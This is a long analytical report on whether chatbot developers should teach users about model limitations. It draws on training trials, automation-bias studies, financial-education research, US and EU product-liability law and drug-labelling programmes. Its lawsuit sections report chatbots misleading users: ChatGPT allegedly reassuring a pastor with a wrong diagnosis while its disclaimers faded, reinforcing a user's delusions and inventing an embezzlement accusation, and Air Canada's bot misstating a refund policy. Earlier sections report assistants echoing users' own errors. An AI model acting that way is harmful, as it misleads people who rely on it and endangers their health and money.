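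Better prompting can still reduce some errors. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had taken a workshop and a control group who had not did the same science task with a language model. The trial recorded what students did, so it is more informative than a survey of intentions. Trained students accepted vague prompts less often than the control group, and when they did accept one, they asked more follow-up questions. Both groups judged the model's answers more accurately after a well-specified prompt, and this advantage was larger for the trained students. Such training does less to address errors that remain even when the prompt is good.

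A user's own mistakes can also carry over into the model's answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Errors in people's own rankings spread into the assistant's advice and made both the advice and the final answers worse. Participants were then trained in prompting, either in general or with a focus on models' tendency to agree with users, and did another task. The assistant copied their wrong rankings less often after the training, but their errors still spread into its answers. Because everyone was trained, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

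Explaining how models are built may add less than its popularity in AI courses suggests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of AI persuasion, 141 people played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 did (55.2 points against 51.4). But trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. If a developer has one minute of a user's attention, it should probably use it to explain the limitations rather than how training works.

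### Twenty hours of training

Physicians received the longest training in these trials and also had the expertise to judge the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

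Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six cases, but the errors were planted in only three. If they did harm only in those three cases, the adjusted loss there was about 28 points.

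Twenty hours of training therefore didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The course halved the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average instead of 14, but it had no effect if they would have lost 14 too.

The gap also probably reflects more than overreliance, because the comparison group got correct recommendations, which likely helped some of its physicians. A physician who spotted and rejected all three planted errors would still have had less help than a colleague in that group. The trial would have needed a group without ChatGPT to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

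Knowing the subject well seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but developers can't give users years of experience in medicine or law. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

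Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Everyday use of a good chatbot builds credibility in much the same way. A user may see hundreds of correct answers after a lesson about errors, and each one makes the lesson seem less necessary.

### What financial education suggests about size and decay

Researchers have spent much longer testing financial education, which also tries to help ordinary people deal with products that the seller understands better. The two best-known reviews seem to disagree. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) found that educational programmes explained only 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviour. *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2020) combined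 76 randomised experiments covering over 160,000 people and found that education clearly helped, improving behaviour by an average of 0.10 standard deviations and knowledge by 0.20.

The headline results are closer than they sound, because they use different units. A correlation $r$ converts to a difference $d$ in standard deviations by

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The first review's average correlation was 0.032. Squaring it gives the 0.1% of variation, and the formula converts it to about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 in the second review.

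The two analyses conflict over randomised experiments. Fernandes and colleagues had only 15 results from these, with an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Kaiser and colleagues had 64 experiments that measured behaviour, and their method allowed a brochure and a semester of classes to have different effects. They also report four data errors they found when trying to reproduce the earlier result. The later estimate is the better guide, mainly because it draws on many more experiments.

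An effect of 0.10 is small but may still be worth having. In F-Secure's survey, about 30% of chatbot users said they check answers regularly. A lesson with this effect would raise that to about 34%, or about 36 million more people for a product with 900 million users. But half of the financial estimates came from programmes with at least seven hours of teaching. A one-minute lesson in ChatGPT would probably change fewer people's behaviour, though it would take far less of their time.

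Quiz results may overstate how much training changes behaviour. In the financial experiments, people's knowledge improved about twice as much as their behaviour. Ayre and colleagues measured large gains in knowledge and intentions, but if AI lessons follow the same pattern, people's checking of answers would improve considerably less.

Both reviews found that effects fade, but they disagree about how far. In the earlier one, even 24 hours of teaching had no significant effect on behaviour after 18.5 months. That estimate relies on the roughly 30 papers that reported how long the teaching lasted and when researchers measured the results. The later review gives these averages for the randomised experiments:

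| Time since the teaching | Effect on behaviour (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Less than six months | 0.099 |
| Six months or more | 0.071 |
| Two years or more | 0.057 |

The first drop is only marginally significant, and the effect after two years is still above zero. People seem to forget part of what they learned and keep acting on the rest.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just in time" education, given shortly before the decision it is meant to improve. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact rate. They estimate that one hour of teaching immediately before the decision has as much effect as 12 hours given ten months earlier. The estimate comes from comparing different studies, not from an experiment that varied the timing, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

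The idea suits chatbots unusually well. A school has to teach pupils about mortgages years before they need one, but ChatGPT can recognise a user's first request for legal citations or a medicine dose. It could then explain what tends to go wrong and how to check, without repeating the explanation every time. The woman with the headphones would get a short lesson about shop policies when she asked about one, rather than when she opened her account.

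### How quickly the lessons date

Financial education is probably an optimistic guide to how long an AI lesson stays useful. Compound interest still works as it did in 2013, but chatbots have changed, so a lesson about them can go out of date even if the user remembers it perfectly.

The Australian health lesson was partly out of date by the time its results were published. Ayre and colleagues wrote its messages between November 2023 and May 2024, tested them in November and December 2024, and published the results in November 2025. In the meantime, ChatGPT became able to search the web and use real sources in its answers. The researchers acknowledge that this overcomes some of the limitations they had taught, although users still have to judge the sources. They expect the skills people need to keep changing.

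The work was not slow by the standards of medical research. But according to the Stanford research mentioned earlier, known weaknesses of language models that disappear last an average of 16 months. A lesson that goes through a full trial and publication before anyone uses it may be partly out of date by then.

The business case that GPT-4 got wrong has the same problem. The consultants used the model as it was in April 2023, and current models may well account for the clues in the interview notes. A consultancy that had told its staff never to use AI for such cases would need to retest that advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the boundary between what AI does well and badly keeps moving, and that workers can't easily tell where it is.

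Updates can also introduce new failures. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem and then seeing the model fail in unrelated ways. A user who had learned where the old model was reliable could then trust the new one where it fails. Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing updated descriptions of a model's weak points with the new model.

Some advice will probably remain sensible for years, such as opening the source, giving the model all the relevant details and checking before an expensive decision. So may asking for the model's view before revealing your own, given how users' errors spread in the survival tasks. A developer could teach these habits once, during onboarding, and use notes in the product, revised with each release, for facts that go out of date quickly, such as which subjects the current model gets wrong.

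A company like OpenAI could also find out quickly whether its lessons work. It could show a lesson to a random half of its new users and, a month later, compare how often each half opens sources for the kinds of answer that are most often wrong. It should make the same comparison for reliable answers, because the lesson shouldn't make people check everything. The company couldn't see checks made outside the chat, so it would also have to survey some users. But it would have results within weeks, while the lesson still described the model people were using.

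## The legal duty to warn and lawsuits over AI errors

Sellers in the United States can be liable for an injury that a reasonable warning would have prevented. This duty to warn is the existing legal duty closest to a duty to teach, and several people who say ChatGPT harmed them are suing OpenAI for breaching it. No court appears to have decided whether a developer's warning about false answers was adequate. But the law on warnings long predates chatbots and gives a fair idea of where these claims are likely to fail.

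### What a plaintiff has to prove

Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its section 2, a product is defective if "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them. States differ in the details, but a plaintiff generally has to show that:

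1. the seller could have foreseen the risk
2. the risk wasn't obvious or generally known
3. the seller gave no warning, or an inadequate one
4. an adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

Even a perfect warning doesn't excuse a defect that a reasonable, safer design would have removed. The Restatement treats design as a separate question, so a plaintiff who loses a failure-to-warn claim can still win a design-defect claim.

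Foreseeability is the easiest point to prove against a chatbot developer. OpenAI publishes hallucination rates for its own models, so it can hardly claim that it did not foresee false answers.

However, most people whom a chatbot misleads have no product claim, because product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial loss. If ChatGPT gives the woman the wrong return period and she can no longer return her headphones, she would generally have no product claim even if the warning was inadequate. The same goes for a wrong figure in a client's report. A claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover financial loss, but US courts mostly reserve it for businesses that supply information to a limited group for a known purpose, and ChatGPT doesn't fit that description well.

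### A defective product or bad advice

Product liability also requires a product, and courts have long refused to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It also rejected the argument that the publisher should have warned readers not to rely on the book completely. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

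A chatbot has features of both a product and a service. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the app Character.AI. The company argued that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to intangible ideas. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She declined to rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

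Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead. The mother had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. The ruling therefore established that such a claim can be made, but it did not decide whether the company's warnings were inadequate. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question.

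Conway's distinction is a problem for someone who relied on a false answer, because a wrong diagnosis looks more like an idea within the app than a defect in it. The plaintiff would have to argue that the app is defective because it was built to answer confidently even without good grounds. The research by Kalai and colleagues would support that argument, since it traces hallucinations to how developers train and score their models.

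Plaintiffs can partly avoid the problem by suing for negligence, which doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a product. California courts are still deciding whether social media features are products, but in March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### The pastor and the recliner

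Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) is the complaint most relevant to the dispute over model limitations because it concerns wrong answers to factual questions. Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. No court has tested his account, which follows.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for practical matters and Bible study. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By early 2025 it was interpreting his test results, drawing up a treatment plan and recommending supplement doses. In June 2025, after severe dizzy spells, he took leave from his church and spent most of his time in a recliner. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and that he was right to rest in the recliner. It also told him he would need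 at least eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. On 13 July he was rushed to hospital with large blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to his lack of movement. One doctor wrote that he didn't believe Winters had dysautonomia.

Tech Justice Law alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer and eventually "disappeared". According to the complaint, however, ChatGPT still mentioned seeing a neurologist and taking medication "with a skilled provider" in June 2025, although each time it went on to give its own advice. If the general pattern is right, studies of medical disclaimers would miss it, because they mostly count disclaimers in answers to single questions and don't follow one user's conversations over months.

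OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and that nobody should rely on it in place of proper medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) also reports that the company says the chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals. This is a reasonable warning, and very close to one Winters says he should have received. The dispute is about whether OpenAI told him clearly enough while he was using ChatGPT.

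Other suits also claim failure to warn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a wrongful-death complaint alleging that ChatGPT gave a user personalised advice on drugs. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* has nearly the same failure-to-warn counts as the pastor's complaint, but it is about emotional dependence more than false answers to factual questions. Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions.

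### What everybody knows

OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to warn Winters because everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, and the surveys give this argument some support. Whether it succeeds depends on how broadly a court describes the danger, as two Texas cases about alcohol show. In 1991 the Texas Supreme Court held that distillers needn't warn that years of heavy drinking can cause alcoholism, because this is common knowledge. But in 1988 a Texas appeals court allowed a claim over an 18-year-old student who died after quickly drinking a lot of tequila, because people may not know that a single session can kill.

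Like the danger of alcoholism, ChatGPT's tendency to make mistakes is widely known. Far fewer people know that it may keep reassuring someone whose symptoms are getting worse. Tech Justice Law accordingly describes the danger narrowly, as incorrect medical advice, improper treatment plans and discouragement from seeing a doctor. It adds that OpenAI advertised built-in safeguards, which would have made users less suspicious.

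Another, less careful complaint against OpenAI comes from the estate of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Rinkerman reports that the complaint lists hallucinations and false citations among the product's "obvious, latent, and inherent hazards". But OpenAI generally doesn't have to warn about obvious hazards, and false citations have little to do with the alleged harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

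### Whether the notice was adequate

Courts usually judge a warning by whether it describes the danger and how serious it is, and whether its placement and form are likely to catch the user's attention. The pastor's lawyers call OpenAI's notice, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info", a "small, meager label". They have a good argument about its content, because it mentions neither health nor what could happen to someone who doesn't check. They say a careful company would have prominently disclosed that the model gives inaccurate medical advice, explained the risks of following that advice and warned users not to substitute the model for a professional.

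OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken this as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and gave weight to its efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

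The ruling offers only limited support for the general notice. During the conversation, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. These targeted warnings gave him specific reasons to doubt the summary. Riehl also already knew that ChatGPT could invent things, and he found out within a couple of hours that the accusation was false. Winters, by contrast, says he believed what he read and acted on it for weeks. *Walters* was also a defamation case about what a reader would believe, so the court didn't decide whether a warning was adequate to protect a user from injury.

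### Whether a better warning would have helped

Many claims will probably fail on causation. A plaintiff normally has to show that an adequate warning would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and the experiments suggest that warnings often don't. If the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested on law-school questions made nobody's decisions worse, it would have prevented mistakes by only about a fifth of the people who made them without it. The coloured numbers in the car experiment were much more effective, but even they would have prevented mistakes by fewer than half.

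| Measure | Misled without it | Misled with it | Share of misled people it would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on logic questions | 56% | 44% | 21% |
| Red and green numbers in car search | 74% | 42% | 43% |

A warning can be worthwhile even if no injured user could win a lawsuit over its absence. If a warning prevented 43% of injuries, a legislator would probably want to require it, but each injured user could show only a 43% chance that it would have prevented their injury, which is less than the 50% the law requires. However, courts don't decide individual cases by averages alone, and a plaintiff can give evidence of having heeded other warnings.

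Some states make causation much easier to prove by presuming that people would have heeded an adequate warning, unless the seller proves otherwise. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted this presumption in a 1993 asbestos case. California's courts, where Winters and many others are suing, have generally declined to adopt it. Someone who never read the existing notice would also have to argue that OpenAI should have put the warning where users couldn't miss it, since better wording alone would have gone unread too.

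OpenAI can also argue that Winters ignored better warnings than any it could have written. By his own account, members of his church thought he was "crazy" for not going to hospital, and his wife, a registered nurse, later pressed him to attend the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. But he also says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he didn't need medical help, and that he had come to trust it more than the people around him. If so, a warning from ChatGPT may have been the most likely to change his mind.

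### A warning doesn't excuse a bad design

The rule that a warning doesn't excuse a fixable defect legally supports the argument for fixing the product instead of teaching the user. A plaintiff following the Restatement would propose a reasonable alternative design. For hallucinations, this could be the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which removed far more wrong answers from GPT-5 than right ones. OpenAI could reply that users also value the lost right answers and that the check requires more computing. A jury would have to weigh these drawbacks against the reduction in errors.

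Tech Justice Law proposes "hard stops" for conversations about medical care and points out that OpenAI already blocks some requests for copyrighted material. Ending every medical conversation would be drastic, particularly for people without a doctor. A more modest alternative would be for the model to keep telling a user with worsening symptoms to get help. Models in 2025 already gave this advice in answers to most single questions.

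A California law quoted by Tech Justice Law also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### How far the cases have got

Few of these arguments have reached a judge. The coordination order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together a group of California suits and halted further challenges to the pleadings, including motions that could have produced a ruling on failure to warn. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a murder and suicide. That suit includes a failure-to-warn claim, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but Seeborg decided only that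 related state cases didn't justify stopping it.

State attorneys general have instead sued under consumer-protection law, which avoids the problem of causation. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice. Texas has also brought a consumer-protection suit, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

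Under consumer-protection law, a state generally has to show that a company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, not that a better notice would have kept a particular person out of hospital. A court can also order a company to change what it tells customers, so these suits could lead to clearer explanations of where ChatGPT fails. But they concern what OpenAI said about safety, and a company can stop overstating its product's safety without teaching users how to use it.

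### When the chatbot speaks for a shop

The woman with the headphones would have a better claim if the shop's own assistant had given her the wrong return period. Something very similar happened to Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to the page with the correct policy, which was that Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel.

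In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had misstated a policy. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a "remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

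That reasoning would make it hard for the headphone shop to rely on "please double-check our policy page", at least if the notice was easy to miss. It leaves open whether a prominent warning beside the return period would have been enough, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. We can also learn little from *Moffatt* about the developer's liability. In *Garcia*, though, Conway allowed claims against Google as an alleged component maker, on the theory that it had helped build its technology into Character.AI. A developer that only sells access to a model has probably done less, but it could still face such a claim if someone got hurt.

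### Europe's new rules

American courts are still divided over whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts it as one, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including those they supply free of charge as part of their business. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can presume either the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

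A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, including its labelling and instructions, as well as foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. Warnings therefore matter, but under the directive's preamble they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability either, so a clause like Microsoft's "for entertainment purposes only" wouldn't protect it from a claim under the directive.

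The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help with the headphones. Consumer regulators can act on a missing warning even if nobody has been injured, as cases in Italy have shown.

It is also unclear whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective. The preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could argue that bad medical advice from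 ChatGPT is also information. A patient could answer that a newspaper prints advice somebody has written, whereas ChatGPT's software produces the advice itself. The patient's argument seems better, because the directive would otherwise cover chatbots in name but exclude most of what they do, though the court may disagree.

### From warning to teaching

The duty to warn covers instructions on safe use as well as warnings of danger, so it already includes some teaching. For a chatbot, "confirm doses with a pharmacist" would be an instruction. The duty can also continue after a sale if the seller learns of a new danger, and the EU directive can make a company liable for defects caused by updates under its control. These rules give developers a reason to keep guidance about a model current.

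But sellers don't usually have to make sure that anyone has learned the instructions. The clearest case is *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design* (2012), about a small plane that crashed in Minnesota and killed the pilot and a passenger. The manufacturer had promised training with the plane, but the pilot hadn't received a flight lesson on using the autopilot to escape from bad weather. The state's Supreme Court held that the duty to warn didn't include a duty to train, and that the manufacturer had met its duty by supplying adequate written instructions. By the same reasoning, a court is unlikely to require OpenAI to train people who ask its chatbot medical questions.

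The comparison isn't entirely favourable to OpenAI, since a pilot receives the handbook with the plane and has to pass a test before flying it. ChatGPT's users have to find the help page that explains its weak points, and nobody tests them. A court could require OpenAI to put a short, specific instruction where users will see it without going beyond the traditional duty. (Makers of prescription drugs can usually meet that duty by warning doctors, but most chatbot users have nobody in between.)

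Liability could also discourage a company from teaching users voluntarily. Someone who takes on a task that others rely on generally has to do it with reasonable care, so a lesson that wrongly described a model as reliable on drug doses could become evidence against its developer. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a vague notice, but that may be a mistake. In *Walters*, ChatGPT had told the journalist exactly what it couldn't do, which helped OpenAI's defence.

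## What drug labels and drug safety programmes show

Governments already make drug companies do much of what a duty to teach would require of AI developers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the wording of drug warnings. For a few dangerous drugs, it also makes doctors, pharmacists and patients complete specific steps before a pharmacy can dispense them. Some of these measures are decades old, and researchers have studied how much patients learned from them and, less often, whether they prevented harm.

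### Four layers

The US system adds measures as a drug's risks become more serious:

1. The label is a long technical document, mainly for doctors, on a drug's approved uses, doses, trial results and risks.
2. A boxed warning is a bordered summary of the gravest risks at the top of the label.
3. A Medication Guide is a paper handout that patients receive with certain drugs.
4. A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme for a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits.

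Some REMS involve only a Medication Guide or letters to doctors. The strictest can require special training for doctors, certified pharmacies, regular monitoring, or a laboratory test or signed acknowledgement of the risks before a patient gets the drug. The FDA can impose these steps only on a drug it would otherwise keep off the market, and they mustn't unduly burden patients' access to it, according to *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. About 4% of drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 needed a REMS of any kind, according to *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*.

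The FDA has largely stopped treating a leaflet as a safety programme in itself. Of the 199 drug safety programmes (REMS) it approved between 2008 and 2011, 119 required only a Medication Guide, a leaflet for patients. By the end of 2011 it had dropped 92 of those 119. By May 2023, 59 of the 63 programmes in force included the strictest kind of measure, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. Medication Guides are still in use, but mostly outside REMS.

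### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Drug makers write labels for doctors partly because US law mostly lets them meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. Under this learned-intermediary rule, they don't also have to warn the patient. The doctor can understand the technical details, knows the patient's history and decides whether the drug is suitable.

Courts have made exceptions where that reasoning fails. Some have required direct warnings in mass vaccination campaigns, where no doctor assesses each person. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court added an exception for drugs that companies advertise to consumers.

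Oral contraceptives are the best-known case. Healthy women usually choose the pill themselves and may see a doctor about it only once a year. In 1970, after Senate hearings on the pill's risks, the FDA required a leaflet in every packet that named blood clots as the most important complication. The agency had first planned about 600 words but settled for about 100. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the maker of a contraceptive pill had to warn users directly. Carole MacDonald had suffered a stroke. Her printed warnings mentioned clots that could kill or form in the brain, but never used the word "stroke". A jury had found that the company adequately warned her doctor but not her, and the court reinstated the verdict in her favour. Most courts in other states have refused to require pill makers to warn users directly.

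ChatGPT's users have even less professional supervision than women on the pill, because they don't need a prescription. The reasoning behind the rule therefore doesn't justify OpenAI leaving the explanation to somebody else. MacDonald's case also suggests that naming the harm matters, which "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fails to do.

### What patients learn from a leaflet

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of drug information that regulators had required or endorsed. The results for Medication Guides were poor. In one audit, 185 guides averaged 1,923 words, and only one was suitable for patients. When researchers tested 449 patients on what the guides said, the average score was 52.7%, and people with low literacy scored about 24 points lower than others. Patients did only slightly better in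 companies' own assessments. Across 66 of these, patients knew 63.8% of what they should have known about a drug's main risk, and only 20 assessments reached the usual target of 80%.

Patients don't seem to notice the problem. In a national survey, 87% of people who remembered getting a Medication Guide rated it from about average to very easy to understand. Users could similarly overrate the clarity of a developer's lesson on model limitations.

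Shorter documents help people understand drug information but may not help them use it to make decisions. In an experiment with 1,397 adults, participants understood two one-page designs better than a four-page Medication Guide, but were no better at applying the information to a decision. Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed a drop in medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths.

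Numbers also convey risk better than words. In one study of 120 patients taking statins, those told that a side effect was "common" put its likelihood at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those given the equivalent number. For "rare" side effects, the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. A chatbot notice that uses "sometimes" or "occasionally" would probably leave users with equally varied ideas of the risk.

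Medicines sold without a prescription are a closer match for chatbots, since buyers have to rely on the packet. Before approving them for sale this way, the FDA may expect evidence that ordinary people can understand the label. In a test of the FDA's model label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, 98.2% of 710 people understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call an ambulance immediately, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence of checking, treating and calling right. In a smaller test of a contraceptive pill's label, people did well on most points, yet 11% failed to recognise that someone who had once had a blood clot shouldn't take the pill. Because a good average score can hide a dangerous misunderstanding, Yang and colleagues want separate pass marks for the most important messages.

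### Isotretinoin and compulsory teaching

The FDA's most ambitious attempt at compulsory teaching concerns isotretinoin, an acne drug first sold as Accutane. It can clear up severe acne that resists other treatments, but it can also cause severe birth defects. About a quarter of babies exposed to it in the womb had deformities of the brain, heart or face, according to Mccullough (2019), in *Tough restrictions have not stopped Accutane pregnancies*. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) recounts how the agency and the manufacturers kept adding measures because the existing ones hadn't done enough:

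| Start | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Warnings on the label and in letters to doctors | Babies were still exposed |
| 1988 | Patient education, reminders and consent forms | 36% of women of childbearing age had no pregnancy test before treatment |
| 2001 | Doctors put a yellow sticker on the prescription to confirm counselling and testing | About 9% of women with a sticker said they had not had a test |
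| 2006 | A central registry, iPLEDGE, blocks the prescription until everyone has completed the required steps | Some patients still become pregnant |

(The label also gained a boxed warning in 1984, according to FDA slides.)

Under iPLEDGE, a patient who could become pregnant signs a consent form and has two negative pregnancy tests before treatment. She commits to two forms of birth control or to abstinence. Every month she has another test and answers online questions about the risks, and her doctor confirms that she has been counselled. The pharmacist can then dispense a 30-day supply of capsules.

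The teaching seems to work. IPMG's *Briefing Document iPLEDGE* (2023), which comes from the drug's manufacturers, reports that in the latest year over 95% of patients who didn't become pregnant passed the monthly quiz at the first attempt, as did over 96% of those who became pregnant. The quiz may be easy, and patients have a strong incentive to learn the answers. Still, ignorance of the facts it covers can't explain most of these pregnancies, just as ignorance can't fully explain why lawyers keep filing invented citations.

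Whether iPLEDGE prevented more pregnancies than the earlier programme is much less clear. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, studied 8,344 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, in the two years before and after iPLEDGE began. Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be chance. There were only 29 exposures in total, so the adjusted results are consistent with anything from a 64% fall to a 61% rise.

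A larger national study, which Mccullough describes, found a pregnancy rate of 0.65% among female patients in 2006 and 0.33% in 2009, compared with 0.29% under the earlier sticker programme. The study relied on reports to the FDA, and a registry with monthly questions about pregnancy probably picks up more cases, so the study may underrate iPLEDGE.

The manufacturers give a more favourable account, putting the pregnancy rate below 1 in 1,000 patients in recent years. They compare this with Canada, which requires consent, testing and contraception but doesn't monitor compliance. IPMG quotes a Canadian rate of 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 patients during treatment. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* gives only 3.1 to 6.2 from the same research, and 24.9 when follow-up continued for up to 42 weeks. The lower range is about 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000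 courses of treatment, close to Kaiser's 2.67 under iPLEDGE. So the compulsory system either did far better than the unmonitored one or made little difference, depending on how researchers count.

The tests have the clearest benefit. By the manufacturers' count, they detected at least 516 pregnancies before the patients took any isotretinoin. A lesson couldn't have detected these pregnancies, because the patients had already tested negative once and may not have known they were pregnant.

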